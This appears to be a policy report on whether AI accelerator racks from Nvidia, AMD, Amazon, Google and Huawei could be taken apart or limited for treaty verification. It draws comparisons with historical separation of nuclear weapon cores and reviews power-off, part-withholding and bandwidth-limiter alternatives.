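Kyber is Nvidia's attempt to fit more GPUs within copper's reach. Nvidia introduced it in March 2025 as a single rack called the NVL576, which would use 600 kilowatts and go on sale in the second half of 2027, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW*. The 576 counted silicon dies, four in each of 144 GPU packages. Nvidia now counts packages, so the 144-GPU rack is the NVL144, and the name NVL576 refers to a different system. An agreement that capped the number of "GPUs" in a group would have to specify whether the cap applied to dies or packages.

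The compute trays in a Kyber rack, usually called blades, stand upright and plug into the front of a midplane, a large circuit board. The NVLink switch blades plug into the back. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* describes 18 columns and four rows of connectors on the first version. The midplane replaces the cable cartridges of the NVL72, so the rack has no NVLink cables to remove.

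That should make little difference to inspectors, because they would rarely choose to remove the cartridges anyway. Pulling out the switch blades would cut NVLink, just as pulling out the switch trays does in an NVL72. The version Nvidia showed in March 2026 has four GPUs on each compute blade, so this would leave groups of four GPUs, as in an NVL72.

Kyber's switch blades are much larger than the NVL72's switch trays. The March 2026 display suggested about six blades per rack, though Nvidia hasn't confirmed the number. At six per rack, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 695 racks and 4,170 switch blades, about a third of the 12,501 switch trays in an NVL72 cluster of the same size. Technicians would move fewer units but need heavier lifting equipment.

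Damage could delay reassembly more than it does in an NVL72. If each GPU has the 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth that Nvidia has planned, it needs 72 wire pairs in each direction, and the whole rack needs

144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs,

four times as many as a GB200 rack. They all run through the midplanes, and the 2025 prototype had roughly 10,000 pins on each side of one board. A technician who bends a pin on an NVL72 cartridge can swap that cartridge. On Kyber the same mistake might mean replacing the midplane, with every blade in that part of the rack out.

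### NVL576 and optics inside NVLink

The other way past the limit is to keep the existing racks and connect them optically. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a new NVL576, which links eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs into one 576-GPU NVLink network. The Decoder reports that the links are a mixture of copper and optics, and that Nvidia has built a working prototype from GB200 hardware. Nvidia had announced a 576-GPU version of the GB200 in 2024, but it needed pluggable optics. Co-packaged optics gives the company a cheaper way to try the idea again.

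Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* describes two versions of the switch tray. The standard version uses only copper. The other has micro-ring modulators in the switch package, like Nvidia's co-packaged network switches, and uses separate laser modules to send NVLink signals over fibre to nearby racks. The GPUs still connect to the switches in their own rack through copper. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a set of notes on the announcement, sums up Nvidia's approach as copper where possible and optics where necessary. It also lists an NVL1152 for Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin, with co-packaged optics between its racks.

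An NVL576 would be easier to divide than a Kyber rack. If inspectors unplugged the NVLink fibres between its racks, eight groups of 72 GPUs would remain, each much like today's NVL72. They could then divide those groups further by pulling the switch trays. But they might miss the NVLink fibres. If they removed only the scale-out transceivers, all 576 GPUs would remain connected and could train about eight times as fast as the 72-GPU racks in the earlier training estimates.

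### The July 2026 report of a delay

In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because its midplane was hard to manufacture without defects. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* says SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version of the Rubin Ultra GPU, and that NVLink switches with co-packaged optics would not arrive until Feynman. If so, the NVL576 could not appear in its planned form with Rubin Ultra. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* adds that the NVL576 would probably be late too, or sell in tiny numbers.

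SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had also dropped the NVL72x2, a substitute for Kyber that would have put two existing racks back to back. Cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". Technicians need to reach the back of an NVL72 to service its cartridges, and a second rack there would presumably block the way. The objection from these large customers is good news for separation, because a design that is awkward to service is usually awkward to take apart as well.

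Tu's *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (2026) reports that Nvidia denied the delay and that sources among Taiwanese suppliers expected little effect on Nvidia's chip plans. In November, Colette Kress, who had just become Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track," without giving a date for Kyber (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion* (2026)). The same month, Nvidia announced a Rubin chip for scientific computing that uses NVLink 7, the version it had planned for Kyber. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) puts that chip in 2028. The date fits a Kyber slip to 2028 but doesn't confirm it, because the chip is a separate product.

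SemiAnalysis's account seems more likely than not to be roughly right, because it names a specific part and manufacturing problem, while Nvidia's replies have been general. Either way, no Kyber rack was on sale in late 2026.

### What Nvidia was selling in late 2026

The Vera Rubin NVL72, the newest system in production, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. The system keeps the nine switch trays and copper NVLink of its predecessors. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia plans to make up for Kyber's delay by selling more of these racks, so inspectors in 2027 would probably find a design they already knew.

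Nvidia has made these racks faster to install. It says its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. In October 2026 it also gave the designs of the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray to the Open Compute Project. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) describes open components for blind-mate cooling and for the links within the rack, along with standard power parts that simplify installation. More firms will be able to make the mechanical parts, so those parts would be poor candidates for storage, but the switch chips remain proprietary to Nvidia.

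Factory assembly may weaken separation more than any change to the rack. Nvidia's DSX POD is a reference design for containers that hold complete Vera Rubin systems, and deliveries should start in early 2027. Nvidia says partners will cable the racks together and test the systems before shipment, cutting setup time at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. That claim is untested, and it covers only the work at the site, not the wait for an order. But a party that already owned spare containers could have a new cluster running in about the time it would take to reassemble an old one, so an agreement would have to count the containers wherever they were.

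Nvidia has also kept the eight-GPU server in its Rubin generation. The HGX Rubin NVL8 joins eight Rubin GPUs over NVLink in a conventional server, and Nvidia says that Oracle plans to offer it. Unplugging the server from its network would leave a much smaller group of linked GPUs than an NVL72 rack, but still a powerful one. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) gives the server's dense training speed as 270 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. By the MIRI draft's method of counting, that equals about 68 H100s, four times the threshold for a covered cluster.

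### AMD and Amazon

AMD's Helios rack is the closest to Nvidia's design. It connects 72 MI455X GPUs through switch trays in the same rack, using chips made for Ethernet, the ordinary data-centre network standard, while Nvidia uses its own. AMD claims 260 terabytes a second of scale-up bandwidth for Helios. Nvidia claimed the same for its Vera Rubin rack until September 2026, when it quietly lowered the figure to 216. TechRadar notes that no one has checked either company's figures with benchmarks.

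Each Helios GPU has 18 links, which AMD spreads across different switch trays. AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) claims that if a tray fails or needs replacing, the rack reroutes traffic and the job keeps running. As with an NVL72, inspectors would therefore have to take every switch tray, because removing one or two would only slow the rack down.

AMD also lets operators split the rack into smaller groups in software. Operators could undo the split about as easily as they made it, so it would not be a substitute for removing the trays. AMD denied a SemiAnalysis report that the MI455X might be late and said Helios was still on track for the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*.

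Chu and colleagues name Amazon's own accelerator, the Trainium 3, among the systems catching up with Nvidia's racks. Amazon sells it in groups of up to 144 chips, which appear to span two racks with copper cables between them. Nvidia's customers turned down a similar layout, but Amazon operates the racks itself and can train its own technicians to service them. Inspectors could unplug the cables between the two racks by hand and then remove the switch trays.

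### Google's optical circuit switches

Google was linking racks of accelerators into much larger groups years before Nvidia sold the NVL72. A pod of its Ironwood TPUs, which Google began offering widely in late 2025, has up to 9,216 chips in one scale-up network. Each chip connects directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, although Kohli and Teissier describe such pods as all-to-all. Data for a distant chip passes through others on the way.

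A rack holds 64 chips, in a block four chips wide, four deep and four high. Copper joins the chips within the block. Each of the block's six faces has 16 chips on it, so

6 × 16 = 96 links

leave the rack as light. They run to optical circuit switches, boxes that use tiny mirrors to steer a beam from one fibre to another without converting it to electricity. By moving the mirrors, Google can choose which racks are neighbours and can route around a broken one.

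Google's published design for an earlier generation, TPU v4, needs only 48 of these switches for 4,096 chips. The same number of GPUs in NVL72 racks would need about 512 switch trays. Inspectors could collect all 48 switches in a day, splitting the pod into 64 separate racks.

But a violator could reconnect the racks without the switches. The transceivers would still be in the racks, and technicians could run fibres directly from one rack to the next, as Google did in its pods before it had optical switches. A 4,096-chip pod has 3,072 links between racks, or 6,144 fibre ends. If each end takes one to three minutes to plug in, ten technicians could finish in one to three days. The links could no longer be rearranged automatically, but the pod could still train models. For TPUs, inspectors should store the transceivers as well as the switches.

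Google puts Ironwood's speed at about 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second per chip, so a 64-chip TPU rack counts as roughly 150 H100s, about nine times the MIRI threshold. TPUs are also spreading beyond Google's own data centres. Observer reports that sales of TPU systems contributed to the 103% growth in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An agreement that covered only Nvidia's racks would miss a growing share of the hardware.

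### Huawei and Delos Data

Huawei uses optics more heavily than any other maker. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend accelerators across 16 racks and uses pluggable optical transceivers for the scale-up network. Huawei accepts the extra power use because each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's, and joining more chips can make up some of the difference.

The CloudMatrix is probably the easiest of the large systems to separate. Its accelerators sit in servers of eight, and copper connects only the accelerators within each server. Inspectors could shrink the scale-up network from 384 chips to eight by pulling the transceivers from the servers, without draining coolant or lifting a tray. Each of its Ascend 910C chips does roughly 0.8 times the work of an H100, so a server would count as about six H100s, well below the MIRI threshold, though servers in the same hall still count together. The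 weakness of this method, as with older clusters of eight-GPU servers, is that a government could easily stockpile spare transceivers.

Huawei has announced much larger successors, which it calls SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950, planned for late 2026, would have 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, planned for a year later, would have 15,488. Fibre would still connect the cabinets.

Delos Data, a start-up, wants to put scale-up ports on the front of ordinary servers, where operators could connect them with cables and choose how many GPUs to group together. GamesBeat's *Delos AI improves inference with 1,000X higher scale* reports that the company aims to reach thousands of accelerators and planned wider availability for the fourth quarter of 2026. The article repeats the company's claims. If the product works as described, inspectors could cut the scale-up network at the front panel, but an operator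 could also extend it across a hall by adding cables.

The table's fourth column gives the largest group of accelerators that would still be connected by fast links if inspectors unplugged every fibre and left the rest of the hardware in place.

| System | Accelerators in the scale-up network | Medium | Group left without fibres | Other removable parts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
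| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | Copper | 72 | Switch and compute trays, cable cartridges | Shipping |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Copper | 72 | Switch and compute trays | Shipping |
| Nvidia Kyber NVL144 | 144 | Copper midplane | 144 | Switch and compute blades | Announced, reportedly for 2028 |
| Nvidia NVL576 | 576 | Copper within racks, fibre between them | 72 | Trays, laser modules | Announced, with a working prototype |
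| AMD Helios | 72 | Copper | 72 | Switch and compute trays | Due in the second half of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | Up to 144 | Copper | Up to 144 | Trays, cables between racks | Shipping |
| Google Ironwood | Up to 9,216 | Copper within racks, fibre between them | 64 | Transceivers, optical circuit switches | Shipping |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | Mostly fibre | 8 | Transceivers, switches | Shipping |
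| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | Copper within cabinets, fibre between them | Probably 64 | Transceivers or other optics | Announced for late 2026 |
| Delos Data | Thousands (claimed) | Cables at the front panel | One server, if the cables are removed too | Cables | Announced |

### Where the designs agree and differ

Nvidia, AMD and Amazon have all settled on racks of about 72 accelerators, with the switches in separate trays. The racks are this size because copper links only work over short distances. The switches have their own trays so that operators can replace a faulty one without touching the accelerators, which reduces costly downtime. Inspectors could use nearly the same procedure on all three companies' racks. All three also use fibre between racks, and the new USFP format from Nvidia and Cisco suggests that much of it will keep plugging into removable modules.

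The systems differ most in the number of accelerators in one scale-up network, which ranges from 72 to more than 9,000. For separation, though, the number connected by copper matters more. A Google pod has 128 times as many accelerators as an NVL72, but unplugging its fibres divides it into groups slightly smaller than an NVL72. By this measure, Kyber is the only Nvidia design that would make separation harder, because it would double the size of the group that inspectors could divide only by pulling out blades.

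A rule that limited traffic between "racks" or "pods" would therefore treat makers very differently. If it limited traffic between whole scale-up networks, Google could keep 9,216 chips together and AMD only 72. If it limited traffic between racks, Google's and Huawei's customers would lose a scale-up network they use every day, while most of Nvidia's would lose only their scale-out network. Negotiators could avoid this problem by defining the unit by computing capacity, as the MIRI draft does, but the amount of dismantling required would still depend on the maker.

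### If the optics moved onto the accelerator

None of the systems in the table is known to put optics in the accelerator's package, but several companies are developing parts that would make this possible. Lightmatter's design stacks the processor on top of a photonic chip, with the modulators about a tenth of a millimetre below the circuits that drive them. Madhavan and colleagues say that a GPU built this way could exchange more than 64 terabits a second, counting both directions, compared with 14.4 for a Blackwell GPU. They estimate its reach at about a kilometre.

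If the optics were packaged with each accelerator, inspectors could no longer collect the transceivers separately, because removing the optics would ruin the chip. The light would still have to leave through fibres, which would presumably have connectors somewhere, since the factory needs to attach them and operators need to be able to replace trays. Inspectors could therefore still disconnect the accelerators, probably without removing any trays.

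Reconnecting them would also be quick. At Madhavan and colleagues' figure of about 1.8 terabits a second per fibre, a GPU would need up to 36 fibres, or three 12-fibre plugs. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 300,000 plugs, and at one to three minutes each, the 400 technicians in the earlier estimate would need one to four days. Refitting the switch trays of an NVL72 cluster would take at least as long, and the stored part here would be ordinary fibre, which a violator could buy anywhere. A useful agreement would have to require that the switches be stored too, and that inspectors check that nobody has wired the accelerators directly to one another.

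Inspectors could also store the lasers, depending on which optical technology is adopted. Kohli and Teissier compare five ways of putting optics beside a processor. Two use ring modulators, which need light from an external laser module, so removing the modules would stop the accelerators from communicating. The other three generate light inside the package, with tiny lasers or LEDs, and would leave inspectors only fibres and switches to remove. Kohli and Teissier prefer tiny lasers, partly because they avoid the cost of the external module, but this option is worse for inspectors.

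Longer reach would matter even more than the loss of the transceivers. Today the one-metre limit helps inspectors by keeping the fastest copper links inside cabinets that they can see and count. With a reach of a kilometre, a maker could spread one scale-up network across a whole hall and space the racks out to make cooling easier. The scale-up and scale-out networks would become harder to distinguish, and inspectors could no longer assume that the links between racks were the slow ones.

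Repairs are one reason to expect this change to come slowly. An operator can replace a failed transceiver in a few minutes, while a failed optical engine on a GPU could mean losing the whole GPU. Kohli and Teissier cite a test by Meta and Broadcom in which co-packaged optics ran for more than a million device-hours without a link dropping out, and they propose spare channels to cover the failures that remain. Operators will want similar evidence for optics next to a hot processor. Cost is another reason. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (January 2026) that pluggable modules remained the default because they are relatively cheap, familiar and interchangeable between makers.

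## Has integration ended separation in nuclear weapons?

Integration ended separation in American nuclear weapons. Early American bombs had a removable nuclear core, which a civilian agency kept. Designers began building the core into the weapon in the late 1950s, but by then the armed forces had already taken over most of the separated parts. Analysts have long believed that India and China store warheads apart from missiles. Sealed launch canisters may be ending that practice, though the evidence is thinner than for the United States.

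### The removable capsule

Most early nuclear bombs worked by implosion. High explosive surrounded a hollow metal sphere, the pit, and squeezed it until the fissile material (plutonium or enriched uranium) started a chain reaction. From the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, American bombs carried their fissile material in a capsule that crews could remove and store elsewhere. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the resulting control as "absolute, not probabilistic", with deliberate human action as the only exception. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, which designed the weapons' electrical systems.

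The capsule mattered most in accidents. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) lists a 1958 case in South Carolina in which human error on a B-47 bomber set off a bomb's explosive and damaged civilian property. The bomb had no capsule in it, so there was no nuclear explosion.

At first, crews inserted the capsule by hand in the bomb bay after takeoff. Some later bombs used a motor-driven screw to insert it in flight. According to Sandia Corporation, preparing a bomb took many hours in the late 1940s and a few hours or less by the early 1950s.

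Stevens explains that the early bombs ran on wet batteries, which crews had to charge before a mission and which lasted less than a month once installed. Charging took longer than any other step in preparing a bomb, including inserting the capsule. Keeping the capsule separate therefore did little to reduce the military's readiness as long as charging remained the slowest step.

### Who kept the capsules

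The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons in the hands of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). *Guarding the guardians*, a study of how custody policy evolved, calls this "assertive" civilian control. In July 1948 Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the stockpile to the armed forces. Truman refused, but over the next eleven years he and President Eisenhower transferred most of it to them in steps. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes these transfers.

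| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Truman lets the military store bombs without capsules in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier |
| 1951 | Truman transfers the first nuclear components to the military, and the Air Force moves them to Guam |
| 1953 | Eisenhower lets the military keep as many capsules as bomb bodies at overseas sites and on ships where the US alone decides |
| 1955 | Eisenhower gives the military custody of weapons at its bases, except those above 600 kilotons |
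| 1956–57 | Military officers replace civilians as the AEC's custodians of the larger weapons |
| 1959 | Eisenhower gives the military custody of every weapon stationed at its bases and on its ships |

Each step made the next easier to justify. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted bomb bodies overseas so that bombers could strike sooner, with only the capsules left to fly out. Eisenhower sent matching capsules in 1953 because the bodies were useless without them, according to an AEC paper that Belk passed to the White House in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961).

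The 1955 compromise on large weapons soon conflicted with how crews handled bombs. Nobody could insert a capsule into these weapons unless an AEC custodian approved and was present. Crews had to fit the capsule into the insertion mechanism before loading the bomb, so if they loaded the bomb before the order came, they had to unload it to fit the capsule. A practice alert in June 1955 had also exposed serious delays in handing over weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons in an emergency, and the AEC began to let military officers act on its behalf.

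Civilian control also became harder as the stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959. At one storage site in 1950, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who did the inspection and maintenance. The AEC had legal custody, but the people able to assemble the weapons worked for the military, which the AEC was meant to restrain. By its account, the AEC controlled less than a tenth of the stockpile by 1961.

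The capsule remained removable for most of this period, but how far away it was kept and who guarded it changed. In 1955 the Joint Chiefs made it a rule to store nuclear components close to the forces that would use them. Keeping the capsule in a bunker on the bomber's own base still protected against accidents but added little delay.

### Building the core in

In a sealed-pit weapon, the factory encloses the fissile material in the explosive, and the user can't take it out. The first was the W25, a warhead for the Air Force's air-to-air Genie missile. Sandia produced an emergency version in December 1956, and regular production began in 1957.

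Stevens says the design was attractive mainly because it used fissile material more efficiently. Sandia Corporation gives the same reason and describes two other changes at about the same time. As the stockpile grew, maintenance required too many people, so designers wanted "wooden bombs" that crews could leave on a shelf like a piece of wood. Faster Soviet delivery systems also shortened the warning time the United States could expect, so the military wanted weapons ready within minutes.

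New batteries helped with both. Thermal batteries are inert until an electrical pulse heats them, and then they deliver power at once. Earlier batteries had to be charged, which hid the delay from inserting the capsule. With thermal batteries, inserting the capsule would have been one of the main delays left between an order and a launch.

Sealed pits were adopted for reasons other than safety, and they made weapons harder to keep safe. Because the fissile core was no longer kept apart from the explosives, designers had to rely on making an accidental nuclear yield unlikely. They eventually aimed for no more than one chance in a million, per exposure to an accident, of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The requirements for the earliest sealed-pit weapons were looser, between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. Accidents could now also scatter plutonium, which became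 a public issue after bombers crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

Some officials saw the problem early. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force and a former president of Sandia, was reportedly worried about the W25, and in February 1957 the military set up a board to review 14 sealed-pit projects. It made 18 recommendations within seven weeks. The projects were already in development by then, so the board considered how to make sealed weapons safe enough, not whether to seal them.

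### Arming plugs and electronic locks

Separation continued for a time after pits were sealed, because officials found smaller parts to hold back. When the United States stationed weapons with NATO allies, American custodians kept the capsule or, for a sealed-pit weapon, a plug that it needed to detonate. For the Nike Hercules air defence missile, they also kept the igniters for the rocket motor and controlled the firing console. As late as 1969, American custodians controlled the Nike Hercules plugs at sites that the National Guard ran inside the United States.

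These removable parts disappeared where speed mattered most. The Department of Defense considered it impractical to remove a part from the Thor and Jupiter missiles, because putting it back would delay a launch too long. It relied instead on agreements with the host governments and a requirement that an American take part in the launch. The US Navy had long insisted on a removable part that a local commander could hold, but Stevens writes that the delay from putting it back became intolerable for the warheads on the Navy's submarine missiles.

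Sandia Corporation warned in 1961 that a growing number of ready weapons, some of them with allied forces, made deliberate unauthorised use a serious hazard. It concluded that keeping the nuclear material separate from the rest of the weapon, the basic safety feature of older weapons, was "not consistent with a ready alert posture". It recommended coded switches inside the warhead instead, but cautioned that an enemy might find a way to use them to disable part of the arsenal. Stevens dates the arrival of these locks, called Prescribed (later Permissive) Action Links, to 1960–62. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in Europe.

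A lock does part of what the capsule did by making a stolen or seized weapon hard to use. But a government that holds the code can open the lock in moments, so the lock gives other countries no warning.

### Missiles in canisters

In India and China, the separation in question is between the warhead and the missile. A canister is a sealed tube that protects a missile during storage and transport and serves as its launcher. Crews can fit a warhead to an exposed missile shortly before launch. Opening a canister in the field to fit one would be awkward and would undo much of the canister's protection, so many analysts infer that missiles in canisters will have their warheads fitted in advance.

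India has tested its Agni-V and Agni-P ballistic missiles from canisters. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists have written that a canister allows India to keep the warhead permanently attached, and so to launch much faster. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote more tentatively in its 2025 yearbook that India's new canister missiles might be able to carry warheads in peacetime once they entered service. Neither organization has shown that India has kept warheads attached to these missiles.

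China is the better test, because it has had canister missiles for much longer. Its DF-31 entered service around 2006, yet more than a decade later the US Defense Department still judged that China kept the warheads, missiles and launchers of most of its nuclear force separate in peacetime. Evidently, a government can put missiles in canisters without fitting the warheads. SIPRI estimated for the first time in its 2024 yearbook that China might have some warheads deployed on missiles, 24 out of about 500. If so, the likelier cause is a decision to keep some missiles on higher alert, since China already had the canisters.

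The canister does make that decision harder for outsiders to see. Satellites can sometimes observe the convoys and storage sites that a separated force depends on, but they can't see whether a closed canister contains a warhead, which is partly why the published estimates are uncertain. For an agreement that relied on separation, parts that inspectors can't confirm are separate would be nearly as unhelpful as parts that can't be separated.

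### How far does the comparison with AI racks hold?

In each of these cases, separation needed a joint that users could open, and it weakened when governments wanted faster use or better performance. Makers of AI racks have likewise closed the joints nearest the chip to improve performance, but the switch trays and fibres are still removable.

Designers sealed the pit mainly to use fissile material more efficiently, which also suited a military that wanted bombs needing almost no maintenance. Racks, by contrast, need frequent, quick repairs, so their owners have a reason to keep the remaining joints separable. That would change if trays became so reliable that owners rarely had to replace them, and makers of co-packaged optics already promote reliability as a reason to integrate more.

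A bomb without its core can't produce a nuclear explosion, but a rack without its switch trays can still run models and train small ones slowly. Separation is therefore easier for a rack's owner to accept, because the owner can keep serving users, but it is also a weaker safeguard.

Other states would have more time to respond to the reassembly of an AI cluster than to the arming of a bomb. A bomb was ready to use once a crew had put the capsule in, so the hours this took were nearly all the warning there was. A reassembled cluster would still need days or weeks to train a large model, in addition to the time spent on reassembly.

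The removed parts also differ in how easily a cheater could replace them. Only a few governments could make capsules in the 1950s, and the United States had too little fissile material to make many spares. Switch trays come from a commercial production line, and operators have good reason to keep spares. Inspectors have struggled with hidden stocks before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that early nuclear nonproliferation inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

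The largest difference between the two cases may be who agreed to the separation. In the United States, one part of the government held the capsules back from another, and the President could end the arrangement with a signature. Soviet inspectors never checked where the capsules were, and nobody designed the system to warn Moscow. If an AI agreement put switch trays in another country's custody, a government that wanted them back would have to ask for them or seize them, and the country holding them would notice either way.

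But the argument that brought the capsules closer to the bombers could come up again. The Joint Chiefs said that American forces could not wait for parts to arrive if the other side struck first. A government in an AI agreement could say that it needs its switch trays on site in case a rival starts training, and each party would have the same reason to ask. If negotiators agreed, the trays would still be out of the racks, but transport would no longer delay their return, and a large workforce could reinstall them in two to six days.

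## What could an agreement do instead of taking racks apart?

An agreement could leave racks whole and have inspectors switch them off and monitor them, or attach devices that slow or record the traffic on their external links. These measures take less labour than removing trays, but a government that expelled the inspectors could reverse most of them within a few days. Manufacturers could also design racks that are easier to divide, though they have little commercial reason to.

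### Powered-off racks under watch

A rack can be switched off whatever its design. *Article VII* of MIRI's If Anyone Builds It draft treaty, which covers chip monitoring, makes this the fallback for sites where other checks can't rule out prohibited work. In-person inspectors, or another method that the treaty's agency approves, must then keep confirming that the hardware stays off.

Confirming that a rack is off is much easier than working out what a running rack is doing. A GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, so the 1,389 racks of a 100,000-GPU cluster would draw up to 197 megawatts. Even one running rack would show up on a power meter in a hall that was supposed to be shut down, and the operator would have to remove its heat.

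Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as reliable even when every other check leaves doubt, because an operator whose chips are all in one facility can cut their power from a single point. The operator can also restore power from that point. Starting and testing the racks would take a day or two, or less if the operator skipped tests, though coolant that had stood still for months might need treatment first. Almost all the warning would therefore come from inspectors noticing the restart. If the government had already expelled the inspectors, other states would have to treat the expulsion as the warning.

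Powering off the racks also ends all permitted use. If GPUs costing about $3.1 billion stay useful for five years, leaving them idle wastes about $1.7 million a day. That might be acceptable for a short pause or a single disputed site, but it would be hard to sustain across an industry. Nobody has applied the method to AI chips under a treaty, although nuclear inspectors have relied on cameras and seals for decades.

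Like all the other measures here, power-off covers only the racks that inspectors know about. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal in which two countries move their chips to licensed sites open to each other's auditors. The planners estimate they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the 1.5% not found would be about 300,000 chips, three times as many as in the cluster above.

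### Withholding a few shared parts

Inspectors could remove parts that serve the whole rack and leave the compute trays in place. The candidates are the switch trays, the power shelves and the cooling equipment. Removing either the power shelves or the cooling equipment would stop the rack from running at all.

A GB300 rack has eight 33-kilowatt power shelves, which supply up to 264 kilowatts in total. The rack draws at most 142 kilowatts, so five shelves are enough for full power. Lenovo Press lists racks with six or eight shelves, depending on how much redundancy the customer wants. Inspectors could therefore remove two or three shelves from an eight-shelf rack without slowing it. Leaving only one shelf would cut the rack to less than a quarter of its normal power, but that would slow inference as well as training.

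Removing all the shelves from the 100,000-GPU cluster would mean storing 11,112 of them. The shelves have no coolant to drain, so two people might refit one in 10 to 30 minutes. At that rate, the 400 technicians assumed earlier would need one to three days to refit them all. A violator would save some of that time by refitting only five shelves per rack, and it could also buy replacements from several firms.

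The cooling equipment has fewer pieces. A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through one or more racks, and the chips soon overheat if it stops. If each unit can carry away a megawatt, it serves seven racks, and the cluster needs about 200 units. The units are heavy, and technicians would have to reconnect the pipework, but this is ordinary industrial plumbing that a government could prepare for.

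Switch trays are a better choice for an agreement than either of these. The rest of the rack works without them, and only Nvidia makes the chips inside them. Removing them would hurt users of the largest models. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the AI hardware verification company Lucid Computing, estimates that a model the size of Anthropic's Fable has six trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up three terabytes, the GPU memory of 2.6 GB300 compute trays. Trays could split such a model over the ordinary network, but inspectors would then have to allow that network to be fast enough to help with training.

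### Bandwidth limiters

A bandwidth limiter lets a rack keep its outside connection but caps how much data crosses it. In Lucid Computing's design, each rack of 72 GB200 GPUs has a device on its uplink that limits average traffic over a minute or an hour. The limit is high enough to serve users but too low for the rack to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. A load balancer assigns users' requests to racks at random, presumably so that the operator can't steer hidden messages to a chosen rack. The 30.5 terabytes of fast memory are inside the rack, so coding agents could reload some of their stored context without using the uplink.

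A limiter works only if inspectors close every other way out of the rack. A GB300 rack can send 7.2 terabytes a second to other racks, according to figures in Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture*. Slow ports matter too, including the one-gigabit Ethernet port on each tray. Together, 18 of these could carry 2.25 gigabytes a second, 225 times a limit of 10 megabytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their own monitor watched only the main network card and the links inside each server, and that a complete one would have to include the management networks.

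They also report that the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype limiter in 2026 that works on single trays. It runs on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and memory. According to Nvidia's *Networking Hardware*, the storage card in every GB300 compute tray is already a DPU, the BlueField-3. Inspectors could unplug the tray's other network cards so that data could leave through the front only by way of the DPU. In principle, the inspectors could control the DPU while the operator controlled the rest of the tray.

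Unless inspectors also removed the switch trays, data could bypass these limiters over NVLink, so 18 limiters would do no more than one at the edge of the rack.

A limiter's reassembly time depends on what it replaces. If a violator only has to change the settings on a DPU, it could lift the cap in minutes. If inspectors have unplugged the fast fibres and routed the rack's traffic through a separate slow box, the whole delay comes from plugging the fibres back in, which would take 400 technicians one to three days across the cluster.

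How strict the cap must be depends on training methods that need little communication. In DiLoCo, the best known, each machine trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the machines average their copies. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used it on their two servers, with 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm still detected it, because the exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. But a violator could stay under a cap of 1 megabyte a second by spreading those 100 gigabytes over 28 hours.

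Larger models make this harder. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each exchange would be about 1.3 terabytes, which takes 37 hours at 10 megabytes a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the racks exchange data every 500 steps, they would train for 83 minutes between exchanges. Racks that waited for each exchange to finish would therefore train about 28 times slower than without the cap. At 1.4 megabytes a second, they would train nearly 200 times slower. A violator could compress the exchanges or make them less often, though this might make the model worse. This is a good reason to keep the cap close to what inference needs.

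Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy a software monitor or limiter in a couple of person-weeks. A company could adopt one before any law required it. A hard cap is safer than an alarm because it restricts traffic whether or not anyone is measuring it. Their monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so a violator could time its traffic to fall between readings until it triggered a separate alarm set at 2 gigabytes an hour.

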